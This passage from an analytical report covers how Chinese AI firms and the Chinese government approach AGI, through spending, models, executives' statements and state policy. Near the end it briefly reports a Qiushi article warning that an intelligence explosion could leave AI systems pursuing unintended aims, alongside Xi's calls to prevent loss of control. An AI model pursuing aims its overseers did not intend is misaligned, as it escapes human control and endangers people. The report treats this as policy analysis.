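Tencent reveals less. It said that use of the Hy3 preview grew about twentyfold, but didn't give the starting level. Its spending is easier to estimate. 未尽研究 says that Tencent and Alibaba together spent about 120 billion yuan on AI capital expenditure in one quarter. Alibaba's total for April to June was 67.8 billion yuan, which leaves roughly 52 billion for Tencent. If ByteDance is spending $70 billion this year, its quarterly average is about equal to Tencent's and Alibaba's combined spending.

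Tencent is spending money on larger models and researchers from OpenAI, as well as on features for WeChat. When a Reddit user asked in November whether Hunyuan could catch up despite the chip restrictions, its team said it was getting as much as possible out of the resources it had. The team didn't say how much of those resources Yuanbao and WeChat were using.

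## Baidu, 01.AI, Baichuan and MiniMax: companies that put applications first

Like ByteDance and Tencent, Baidu has an older business, internet search, that can help pay for AI research. But its founder and chief executive, Robin Li, says he doesn't think about AGI much. Two start-ups, 01.AI and Baichuan, once talked of building AGI and then settled for narrower work. These three companies are the best evidence that Chinese firms choose applications. MiniMax is a weaker example, though many people would include it.

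### Robin Li's argument

Baidu launched its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, earlier than most of its Chinese rivals, and Li was already telling people to focus on applications instead of models. That November, a month after Baidu released a new model, he called building AI models an "enormous waste of social resources" (Confino, 2023). Li was objecting to the number of companies training similar models. Baidu already had a model and would have gained if those companies had become its customers.

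He has repeated the argument every year since. *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu, 2024) reports him saying that open and closed models are both useless without applications. In April 2025 he said that models and chips, however advanced, were "essentially meaningless" without applications, according to *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless* (Zhang, 2025).

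Li gave his reasons most fully in a November 2025 interview with TIME, published as *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026). He described the AI industry as a pyramid in which chips capture most of the value, models perhaps a tenth as much, and applications even less. He thinks this can't last, because the money for chips and models eventually has to come from people who find the applications useful. He also expects only a few foundation models to survive.

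This is a good argument for building applications but a weaker one for neglecting models, since an agent that can do a whole job is worth far more than one that can do half of it. Li partly accepts this, saying in KrASIA's *“You just cannot stop investing,” says Baidu’s Robin Li* that a company has to keep investing to stay at the front of such a fast-moving technology.

### Li's estimate for AGI

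At a conference in Paris in May 2024, Li said AGI was "more than 10 years away", while others were predicting two to five years. He defined it as AI as smart as a human, according to NBC Bay Area.

Eighteen months later, Li told Campbell that he wasn't even convinced AGI existed, but by then he was using the term to mean a single model that is better than anyone at everything. Somebody could doubt that such a model is possible and still expect AI to match an ordinary person within ten years, so the two statements don't show that Li had changed his forecast.

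Li supported his doubts with the example of Einstein, who could not have solved a problem he didn't know existed. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek makes almost the same point when he says that models lack context. Liang concludes that researchers have to find a way for models to learn on the job, while Li thinks Baidu should work closely with the factories and shops that know what their problems are.

By late 2026 Li was still arguing for applications, but he was more worried. In May he urged developers to shift their focus from models to applications and proposed judging success by the number of agents in daily use, because token consumption only measures cost (Caixin, *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success*, 2026). In November he told a business summit in Shenzhen that applications had spread more slowly than expected (TechNode, *Baidu’s Robin Li warns of AI bubble risk*,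 2026). Yicai's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026) adds that he called commercial returns the "most urgent" issue, since AI had not yet raised revenue or profit much at most companies.

His warning complicates the popular view that applications are China's strength. Shen (2026) reports in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* that technology executives and investors had told another Shenzhen summit in June that China was ahead of the United States in everyday AI applications. Li was talking about the whole industry, so he didn't contradict them directly, but a lead in applications is worth less if few of them make money.

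Li blames the slow returns on how companies organise work. Xinhua's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”* (2026) reports his comparison with early factories that bought electric motors but kept their old layout, and so gained little. He offered Baidu as a better example. In a year, the number of agents active there each day rose from about 5,000 to 37,000, and the number of tasks they completed each week from 84,000 to more than a million, according to TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li says AI’s next phase is the “intelligent organization”* (2026). These numbers measure use, but Li's complaint was about profit. Liang would probably attribute the slow returns to the agents themselves, because reorganising a company has limited benefit if its agents can't learn a job.

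### What Baidu earns and builds

Baidu makes most of its AI money from infrastructure, much like the pyramid that Li calls unhealthy. In the first half of 2026, AI brought in 26.1 billion yuan, 51% of what the company calls its general business revenue, according to ChinaTechNews' *Baidu Highlights Massive AI Growth in Latest Financial Report* (2026). AI cloud infrastructure accounted for 16.1 billion of that and applications for 5 billion. Revenue from renting out AI chips more than tripled.

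Baidu has also trained larger models than Li's remarks suggest. Ernie 5.0, which it introduced in November 2025, has about 2.4 trillion parameters, as many as the Qwen3.8-Max that Alibaba previewed eight months later. Li told Campbell that Baidu had trained the model to be good at the skills its products need, such as writing sales scripts for digital presenters who sell goods in live streams. A much smaller model could write those scripts, so Baidu evidently wanted more general ability than that task requires.

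Baidu's newer models are more modest. The Ernie 5.5 Flash preview, released in November 2026, has 280 billion parameters and uses 14 billion for each token, about a seventh as many as Kimi K3. "Flash" usually means a small, fast version, so Baidu may be preparing a bigger one. 环球网 reports that Ernie 5.1 took 6% of the usual pre-training cost for a model of its size. Baidu's training method produces models of several sizes in one run, so this figure may leave out much of the cost of the larger run.

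Baidu's industrial agent Famou also resembles the work of labs that say they want self-improving AI. It looks for better solutions to problems such as factory scheduling, and 环球网 reports a 10% improvement in a control system for an automated port. It came first on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, with the best result on nine of the 15 hardest tasks. An agent that can do this could help a lab build its next model. TechNode (2026) describes "self-evolution" as the central theme of Li's speech in May, although he used it to promote agents for businesses.

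Li doesn't give chips as his reason for preferring applications. He says China is two or three generations behind the United States in AI chips and he would like to have Nvidia's best, but he says the gap won't stop Baidu from building valuable products. Baidu designs its own Kunlun chips, which it used to develop Ernie 5.1. Li was already arguing for applications in early 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H800, so the later shortage can't fully explain his preference. Money plays some part, because he admits Baidu probably can't match what Google and OpenAI invest in training.

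### Ren Zhengfei's contrast

Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, makes a similar argument about the United States and China. In Qian's summary, he says Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence, while China concentrates on using AI to solve practical problems of development.

Huawei gains if others agree with him. It sells Ascend chips, cloud services and complete systems to companies and public bodies that want to use AI, which the government's AI Plus programme encourages. If customers believed that only the most advanced models mattered, they would have more reason to wait for Nvidia's chips.

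Ren's contrast doesn't fit DeepSeek, which is a Huawei customer. American companies also sell AI for plenty of ordinary work, and Eddie Wu talks about superintelligence in the way Ren associates with the United States. Ren is probably describing what he thinks China should do and what Huawei is best placed to sell, so his remarks are poor evidence of what other Chinese companies want.

### Why 01.AI stopped training the largest models

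01.AI, unlike Baidu, did give something up. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, founded it in 2023, and in May 2024 he said he wanted to build the Microsoft of the AGI era. He described his change of plan in an interview with LatePost, which appears in English as Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025). The retreat took less than a year:

| Date | What Lee said or did |
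|---|---|
| May 2024 | Released Yi-Large, then 01.AI's biggest step towards very large models |
| May to June 2024 | Cancelled a larger model, Yi-X-Large |
| October 2024 | Said 01.AI would "never abandon pre-training" |
| January 2025 | Announced that most of the training and infrastructure staff would join a laboratory with Alibaba Cloud |
| Early 2025 | Replaced 01.AI's own models with DeepSeek's free ones |

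The October promise, which TMTPost (2024) reports, was narrower than it sounded, because Lee had already stopped trying to train the largest models. 01.AI was still training smaller ones, such as Yi-Lightning. In January Lee still insisted that pre-training would continue, but only for models no larger than Yi-Lightning.

Chips were a small part of Lee's explanation. He said Chinese companies faced chip limits and raised far less money than American ones. 01.AI's supply had once been fairly good. Fortune (2024) reported that it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the US controls, got more H100s from Alibaba, and supplemented them with H800s. But in January 2025, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, Lee denied a rumour that the company had sold its chips. "We don't own GPUs", he said, adding that it trained its models in the cloud. 01.AI may have got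 rid of the stockpile, or another company may have owned it all along.

Money mattered most. Lee estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 chips would cost $200 million to $300 million a year. 01.AI's 2024 revenue was a little over 100 million yuan, about $14 million, so the chips alone would have cost 14 to 21 times its revenue. He thought a start-up that spent $500 million a year would quickly face hard questions, even if it had raised more than $1 billion. He said pursuing AGI required "ample and even unlimited ammunition", and that 01.AI first had to earn money.

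The controls may have added to this problem by making chips more expensive and investors more cautious. Lee didn't say how much they added, and his calculation assumes that a start-up with enough money could have got the chips.

He was less consistent about whether larger models were still worth training. He told LatePost that it had taken only a year to go from believing in the scaling law, the rule that models improve predictably with more computing power and data, to doubting it. He estimated that going from 100,000 chips to a million might give only three times the benefit. But he told 36Kr the same week that the decision did not come from doubt about the scaling law. He probably meant that larger models would still be better, but not by enough for a small company to recover the cost of training them. 01.AI was also using far fewer than 100,000 chips, so weaker returns at that scale were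 a bigger problem for the American labs, which kept training larger models.

**Free models** better explain why Lee later gave up 01.AI's own smaller models than why he first gave up the largest ones, which he couldn't pay for. In January he said companies shouldn't keep pre-training models that were no better than open ones, but he thought Yi-Lightning was still good enough to justify the effort. DeepSeek released R1 later that month, and Chinese executives began asking for it. 01.AI soon relied entirely on DeepSeek's models, according to The Decoder, and Lee called them his company's "primary bet".

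Lee said many of the researchers still dreamed of AGI and were welcome to join the new laboratory. Alibaba's Tongyi division, which develops Qwen, made offers to the pre-training team. Lee denied having sold the team, though sources told Yicai that the two companies had agreed on a price for around 60 people (*Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team*). China had one fewer company pursuing AGI, but some of 01.AI's staff moved to Alibaba, a richer company that announced a plan for superintelligence nine months later.

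Lee's argument that start-ups couldn't keep up has held up poorly. In March 2025 he expected three Chinese model developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, to dominate (TechNode, 2025). But in September 2026, the two highest-ranked Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index came from Z.ai and Moonshot (范, *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？*, 2026). Lee may still be right about the business side, since both companies still need investors to fund much of their research. He was still running 01.AI in February 2026, when he took part in a public discussion of 2026 as the first year of "multi-agent deployment" (Global AI Innovation Governance Center, *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee*, 2026).

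### Baichuan's turn to medicine

Baichuan also narrowed its work, but its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, never said he was dropping AGI. He started the company in April 2023, and it released several general-purpose models within months. It raised 5 billion yuan in July 2024. In early 2025 it cut the team that sold AI to financial companies, and that April Wang told staff that Baichuan had spread itself too thin and would concentrate on medicine.

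Wang had long described building an AI doctor as a test of AGI. The idea has some merit, because a good doctor has to combine broad knowledge with judgement, ask the right questions and notice what a patient leaves out. But a company can sell a useful medical assistant that does none of this very well, so the ambition does little to commit Baichuan to pursuing AGI.

Its models are better evidence. Baichuan trained its first medical model, the 14-billion-parameter M1 of early 2025, from scratch on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula:

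6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.7 × 10^24 operations

That is more than half of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2's final run. M2 followed in August. Baichuan built it by giving further medical training to a free 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. Baichuan no longer had to pay for the most expensive phase of training, but its model's general ability now depended largely on Alibaba's work.

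M1 suggests that Baichuan still had enough chips for a fairly large training run at about the time it narrowed its business. A chip shortage therefore seems a less likely reason for the change than the cost of competing in general-purpose models and the quality of free models. Wang still refers to AGI when he describes the doctor he wants to build, but Baichuan has stopped doing much of the research that might lead to it.

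### MiniMax's business and its AGI promises

MiniMax, by contrast, has made its promises about AGI more prominent as its sales have grown. Yan Junjie founded the company at the end of 2021, and it released its first text model seven months before ChatGPT appeared. It now develops text, speech, video and music models. 范 doubts that this breadth has brought MiniMax closer to AGI than its rivals, and thinks it stands out more for price than for quality. Qian reports that Chinese peers widely regard it as purely commercial, with no AGI ambition.

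MiniMax's annual recurring revenue had passed $800 million by August 2026, and more than 80% of it came from business customers, according to *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：将一直开源直到实现AGI* (杨, 2026). The usual picture of MiniMax as a maker of consumer apps is therefore out of date.

In July 2026 Yan told his staff in a letter that he would take no pay until MiniMax achieved AGI, and that he would give 4% of the company's shares to employees over four years and another 1% to a fund for open-source developers. 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax闫俊杰：不再从公司领取薪酬 直到公司实现AGI* (2026) says he wrote the letter in response to recent market swings. Giving up a salary costs a founder with a large shareholding very little. The shares are a real sacrifice, since 5% of the company was worth about HK$20 billion at its peak, though the price has since fallen a long way. But most of the shares will help MiniMax keep its staff, which any company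 would want.

In November he promised to keep publishing MiniMax's models until AGI arrives. He made the promise on a podcast with Lawrence Burns, a manager of the investment trust Scottish Mortgage, which had bought shares when MiniMax listed. Investors were therefore the likely audience, as they were for the AGI goal in the company's listing document.

### Where cheap inference leads

字母榜's *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026), an account of that podcast, also explains how Yan links the company's low prices to its research. He says computing power has always been a constraint for MiniMax, so it designs its models to run cheaply and on whatever chips it can get. He wants to spend the savings on post-training and thinks MiniMax might one day have the largest post-training system of any company.

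This works because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, each 50,000 tokens long. MiniMax's M2.5 uses about 10 billion parameters for each token, so at two operations per parameter it needs:

2 × 10^10 × (5 × 10^6 tokens) = 10^17 operations

MiniMax's smaller model can produce about ten times as many attempts as Kimi K3 with the same computing power. This advantage disappears if the smaller model succeeds less than a tenth as often, which is quite possible on the hardest tasks. Efficient inference therefore helps most with work the model can already sometimes do.

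Yan seems aware of the limits. In December 2025 he told Burns that the best Chinese models reached 95% of the performance of the best American ones at a tenth of the cost. He didn't say how he measured performance, and a year later he gave no new figure. But he did say the last 5% might be much harder than the first 95%.

His idea of AGI makes it even harder to separate products from research. Qian quotes his view that AGI is inherently multimodal. If he is right, the Hailuo video models that MiniMax sells are also a step towards AGI, and spending on them is AGI research. Liang, who ruled out video for DeepSeek, would consider that spending a distraction. 杨 reports that MiniMax is now combining its language and video models so that an agent can plan and finish a whole project.

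### AI that writes MiniMax's code

According to Longport, MiniMax said when it released M2.5 in February 2026 that the model wrote 80% of the company's new code and completed 30% of its internal tasks by itself, including some in research and sales.

MiniMax also said it had turned most of the tasks its staff perform into reinforcement learning environments for training its models, and that it already had hundreds of thousands of these. For example, an engineer might fix a bug in the company's software and write a test that confirms the fix. The company can then give a model the broken version and let it practise until the test passes. The next model does more of the engineers' work, which produces more exercises. Each round helps MiniMax sell better coding agents and automates part of the work of building models.

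Qian thinks that by most technical readings MiniMax is attempting recursive self-improvement, although the company never used the phrase. That may be too strong, because AI that writes 80% of the code isn't necessarily doing 80% of the research. People still decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. A company with no interest in AGI would also want AI to write its software. But Qian is right that a company can build the tools that might produce AGI without believing in it.

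For this reason, the label "application company" accurately describes what MiniMax sells but is a poor guide to what its models can do or how far the company will develop them. Baidu and MiniMax both build agents that could speed up AI research, though Li doubts that AGI exists and Yan has tied his salary to it. The label is more informative for 01.AI, because Lee changed what he said about large models and also stopped training them.

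MiniMax has not retreated in the same way. On December 6, 2026, Yan described it as an infrastructure company aimed at the frontier of intelligence, according to 东方财富网's *闫俊杰：MiniMax已成为追求智能前沿的AI原生基建公司* (2026). He said that its M4 model had scored only 50 points in an internal evaluation and that MiniMax hoped to follow it with a more capable version. If the company keeps paying for more capable models when a cheaper one would satisfy its customers, that will be better evidence of an AGI goal than Yan's unpaid salary.

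## The Chinese government: what its plans and speeches say about AGI

Robin Li's advice to developers to build applications is also government policy. For years, officials have urged companies to put AI into factories, hospitals and public offices, and have set targets for doing so. They have mentioned AGI far less often, but it does appear in some of the country's most authoritative documents. Analysts disagree about what these mentions mean and whether anyone is acting on them.

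### The Politburo in April 2023

The Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, held its quarterly meeting on the economy in late April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the official summary, the Politburo gave an instruction to attach importance to "the development of general artificial intelligence" (要重视通用人工智能发展) and, in the same sentence, to pay attention to risks. The translation is from Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*.

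Jiang and Feng of the South China Morning Post translated the term as AGI, though it can also mean general-purpose AI. According to ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, the term had apparently never before appeared in a statement attributed to Xi Jinping. But the sentence containing it follows others about electric cars, charging stations and the power grid. Chan later called the meeting a study session on AI, which makes the remark sound more important than it was.

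The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate points out that the projects involved data centres with just 1,024 chips. If those were H100s, they would need about two months for the final training run of the example model with 40 billion active parameters. That much computing power is useful to a research group, but too little to compete seriously with OpenAI.

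Within weeks, Beijing's city government went further and published measures to promote 通用人工智能. It called the need for computing power "urgent" (紧迫) and planned to pool and subsidise capacity from Alibaba Cloud and a supercomputing centre, give local developers of large models priority, and draw on data centres in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Heide considers this a clear shift towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were building. Chan finds that the city uses the terms AI and AGI almost interchangeably in the document. The two readings are compatible, because the city would have had to help its developers find chips even if it only wanted better chatbots.

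### The study session of April 2025

Xi held a Politburo study session on AI on April 25, 2025. At these meetings an expert usually lectures the Politburo, and Xi then gives his own view. The headline of the official summary included the phrase 突出应用导向, which CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates as "be strongly oriented toward applications". Xi had used similar phrases at the only earlier session on AI, in 2018, but they were much less prominent, as ChinaTalk notes.

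Xi did not mention AGI at the session, but he said that China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to 赢得优势. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* translates this as "gain an advantage", while CSET's translators chose the stronger "win superiority". Xi also admitted that China was weak in basic theory and core technologies. A government that only wanted to spread existing AI would have little need for new theory, so the emphasis on applications doesn't exclude frontier research.

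The lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a specialist in computer vision who also works on robotics. According to Qian, his idea of AGI is a machine that senses its physical and social surroundings, acts on them and adjusts when they change. She considers his lecture the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists influencing the leadership.

But the Party did not publish the lecture, so outsiders don't know whether Zheng talked about AGI. According to ChinaTalk, Party staff choose lecturers because their views already suit Xi, and may have them rehearse up to three times. The invitation therefore shows that the leadership was comfortable with a scientist who thinks about AGI, but it is weaker evidence that he changed anyone's mind.

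### AI Plus

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets to match the government's emphasis on applications. Its policy document on AI Plus (人工智能+) covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035 it wants China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society".

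Particle's *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan With Economy-Wide Adoption Target* describes the 2030 target as integrating AI into 90% of the economy. The target is less demanding than that description suggests, because the State Council did not explain how to measure adoption, and a phone with a built-in assistant might well count.

Chan points out that the opinions don't mention AGI. The policy had the same emphasis before they appeared, when ChinaTalk's Skeptic joked that it meant "AI + literally anything but AGI". Chan compares it to Internet Plus, a 2015 programme that encouraged every industry to go online. He argues that nobody "won" the internet, and that Beijing seems to think about AI in the same way. Arcesati partly disagrees, writing in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

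Scientists can also spend money from an applications programme on other research. Qian finds that state-backed labs interpret AI Plus creatively to justify research aimed at AGI. In September 2025 one of them, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, described a system that records how agents use tools and uses the records in training. The institute claims that the system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. It said the work contributed to the state's adoption targets, while an American lab would probably have called it an early step towards recursive self-improvement. The targets therefore show what officials want from AI in the next few years, but not everything that researchers do with the money.

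### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The government mentioned AGI again in March 2026, in the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. These plans guide budgets and regulation across the country. The plan includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which a forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, translates as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

The plan's next sentence, which Qian quotes, calls for developing general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models in parallel. She argues that 通用人工智能 must therefore mean something else, and that the harmless reading, "general-purpose AI", can no longer be assumed. Johanna Costigan, a contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), still prefers that reading. Qian's argument is stronger, because general-purpose models already exist in China and the plan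 promotes them by name, so it would be odd to ask researchers to look for a path to them.

Chan found the Chinese term for AGI in the national AI plan of 2017, in a line about mathematical models and theories. If that use of the term counts, Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* isn't quite right to call the Five-Year Plan's mention of AGI the first explicit reference in a major national policy document. There was still a real change by 2026, when the government was writing about AGI as something that China might develop.

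The verb is cautious. Trivium suggests that Beijing may doubt whether larger models are the only route to AGI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea. But the government isn't necessarily indifferent to AGI. According to Paul Triolo, another of DigiChina's contributors, it also wants to explore building ultra-large computing clusters, though "explore" probably means that officials have not decided. Such clusters would be expensive, and an AGI project would need them.

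The rest of the plan suggests that the government doesn't expect AGI soon. Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, but AGI gets only half a sentence. The government's 2026 work report, released at the same time, doesn't mention AGI. Costigan concludes that AGI is a long-term goal and not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

The plan's sections on employment and safety also suggest that officials do not expect machines to do most intellectual work by 2030. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes repeated promises to monitor the labour market, retrain workers and benefit from the jobs that AI creates. If officials expected that much automation, they would presumably have planned for more than retraining. The only specific dangers that the drafters name are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

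### Xi on thinking machines

Xi has said more about controlling advanced AI than about building it. On July 17, 2026, he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai with his first speech there. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, as Chan would have predicted. But he also asked a question that doesn't apply to electricity: 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？ In Sinocism's edited translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the question is "when machines begin to think, how are humans to get along with them?"

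Xi called for AI to be "always under human control" and for measures to "forestall loss of control" (失控). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Arcesati writes that she knows of no earlier time he used that term about AI specifically. In January he had used it about future technologies in general.

The word "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy. At the 2025 study session, Xi wanted AI hardware and software to be 自主可控, meaning that China should not depend on foreign suppliers for them. He also wanted AI itself to be 可控, or controllable. Arcesati adds that the word can refer to political control. "Under human control" may therefore mean that an AI system doesn't escape the control of its developers, the Party, or both.

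Observers at the conference came away with different impressions. Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still understood safety mainly as control of information. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that the tone changed because Chinese models are approaching the frontier. When they were far behind, she said, officials could more easily treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem.

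Xi took the same message to Washington in September. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that the Chinese account of his talks with Donald Trump again included the phrase "always under human control". The two governments then announced what the news site's headline called a "super intelligence dialogue". That name is misleading because, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the new term for artificial intelligence. The US rule on remote access to chips uses the term in the same way. Beijing's agreement to the dialogue therefore does not mean that it adopted superintelligence as a goal.

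Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should stay "always under human control". Its account was short and added little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

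Three days before that meeting, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much stronger warning. According to jacquesthibs, it described an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) that might leave AI systems pursuing unintended aims and endanger humanity's existence. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article doesn't call for slower development and may represent only the journal's view, but it shows that editors close to the leadership take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it.

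These statements neither make superintelligence a national goal nor forbid it. Read strictly, "always under human control" would require the government to stop any lab from building a system that nobody could control. But Xi has not said who would judge whether a system can be controlled, what test they would use, or how capable a model could become before it needed to be judged. He has not given a date for AGI either. Eddie Wu presented Alibaba's plan for self-improving AI again two months after the Shanghai speech, and officials made no public objection. They may see no conflict between the plan and human control, or they may doubt that Alibaba will succeed.

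### Where the state puts its money

The state spreads its AI spending widely, and little of it seems to pay for large training runs. The best evidence to the contrary is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund's stake in DeepSeek, whose founder says openly that he is building AGI.

The fund's investment in DeepSeek was probably modest. Liang Wenfeng supplied 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan in the company's first round, and Tencent and CATL were the largest outside investors, so the fund can't have put in much more than 10 billion. The fund started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan for the whole AI industry, only slightly more than Alibaba's capital expenditure from July to September 2026. The state's reputation may help DeepSeek more than its money. Graylin thinks the company's valuation depends partly on an expectation of long-term state support.

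Also in January 2025, the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years, the largest public figure. ChinaTalk's Believer cites it as proof of commitment, though he says it includes loans, bonds and insurance as well as investment. The Skeptic replies that the money is spread across the whole AI industry, including robots, low-flying aircraft and new materials. It comes to 200 billion yuan a year, and Alibaba alone has recently been spending at a faster rate. State banks also tend to avoid the kind of risk that AGI research involves.

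Compute subsidies are more revealing because of the conditions attached to them. Charles Sun of Yale describes the main ones in DigiChina's forum on the plan:

- The finance ministry has proposed treating Chinese products as 20% cheaper than they are when public bodies compare bids.
- Some data centres that install Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half.

These policies reward buyers for choosing weaker chips. A government in a hurry to build AGI would more likely pay for the fastest training runs, regardless of who made the hardware. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium adds that the plan is meant to stop local officials from building badly planned data centres and to move companies onto shared cloud services. Chinese organisations use the cloud about half as much as American ones, which leaves scarce chips scattered among small sites. Sharing chips more efficiently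 would help all users, including the AGI labs, but it isn't a crash programme to build AGI.

Local governments offer start-ups office space, a limited amount of computing power and introductions to officials. Graylin says that local leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A lab with a few hundred researchers and large losses does little for jobs or growth, while a company that sells agents to local factories may help with several of these goals. Central and local governments also want shares in start-ups. Companies that hope to expand abroad often resist, because foreign customers may not trust a partly state-owned firm.

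### The Wuhan programme

The most ambitious local programme is in Wuhan. It is the main case in *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), published by CSET. The paper says that China and the United States are racing to build AGI and that the Chinese government shares this goal with companies and research institutes.

In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a platform for 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence"). An institute linked to Peking University followed in 2022. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, oversaw the creation of a "large-scale social simulator", which models how people in a city behave and interact. Officials could use it to test policies or monitor crowd movements. The researchers expect AI to become more general by learning from the city while helping to run it, and they want to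 extend the system to the rest of China.

This is the strongest evidence that parts of the Chinese state are working towards AGI. Zhu plainly uses "AGI" to mean more than a versatile chatbot, since he also heads a state-backed Beijing institute set up to develop it. China's main science foundation has supported similar simulations in its funding guide for AGI research. Observers who look only for giant clusters of chips would miss these efforts.

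But this evidence is too weak to support the claim of a national race. The 2021 platform's name uses the ambiguous Chinese term, and its immediate purpose was to supply AI to local industry. The computing centre it is built around had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 400 H100s, or 2% of what Liang says DeepSeek has. Wuhan as a whole expected to reach 75 times that capacity in 2025, but spread over several centres with many other users. Hannas and colleagues would answer that Wuhan is trying a method that needs fewer chips. If so, the method's success depends on an unproven theory, and the state has not yet risked much money on it.

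### The dispute over a race

In September 2025, an article in The Wire China called the idea of a race to AGI powerful but misleading. A year later, the same publication ran an essay that blamed this kind of analysis for the surprise over Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. According to the essay, people had seen Beijing promoting AI for economic growth and wrongly concluded that China was "not AGI-pilled", meaning that it didn't take AGI seriously.

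The later essay is right that a deployment policy doesn't prove a lack of ambition. But the models are poor evidence of what the government wants, because private companies built them, largely with private money. They do show that Chinese labs can come close to the frontier without a state-run race. That may matter more to American officials, because their chip controls affect the labs whatever Beijing intends.

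ChinaTalk's Believer has better evidence about officials. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. He called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". His language suggests a race, though Gao is a scientist who runs a large state lab and would benefit if the leadership agreed with him. The Skeptic quotes a more powerful figure, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer may be right to dismiss this as diplomacy.

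Some of the Skeptic's other points are now out of date. In early 2025 he pointed out that no major Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, leaving aside DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. DeepSeek has since raised more than 150 billion yuan, with a little over 50 billion in its first round and at least 100 billion in its second, and Moonshot is worth over $20 billion. But these changes mostly concern investors. His argument about the government has held up better, since Beijing has still not started a central AGI project.

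The two sides are also asking different questions. Hannas and colleagues ask whether AGI is one of the government's goals, which is hard to deny after the Five-Year Plan. ChinaTalk asks whether officials expect AGI within years and think it justifies enormous investment. Nothing in the plan or the budgets suggests that they do. Qian calls this position "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which seems about right.

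A secret AGI programme could make the public documents irrelevant. Chan doubts that one exists, because a government that wanted to hide its interest in AGI would be unlikely to let company founders and state institutes talk about it so freely. A secret project would also need many thousands of good chips, which Chinese companies are struggling to find. He suggests watching three things that would be hard to conceal.

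Beijing hesitated to let in Nvidia's H200 chips and steered companies towards Huawei, which left Chinese labs with less computing power than they wanted. A government racing to AGI would have let in as many as it could, so this is probably the best single piece of evidence against a race. Beijing also has not taken full control of the country's computing power. It is building a national network to share it, but Alibaba, Tencent and the others still run their own data centres.

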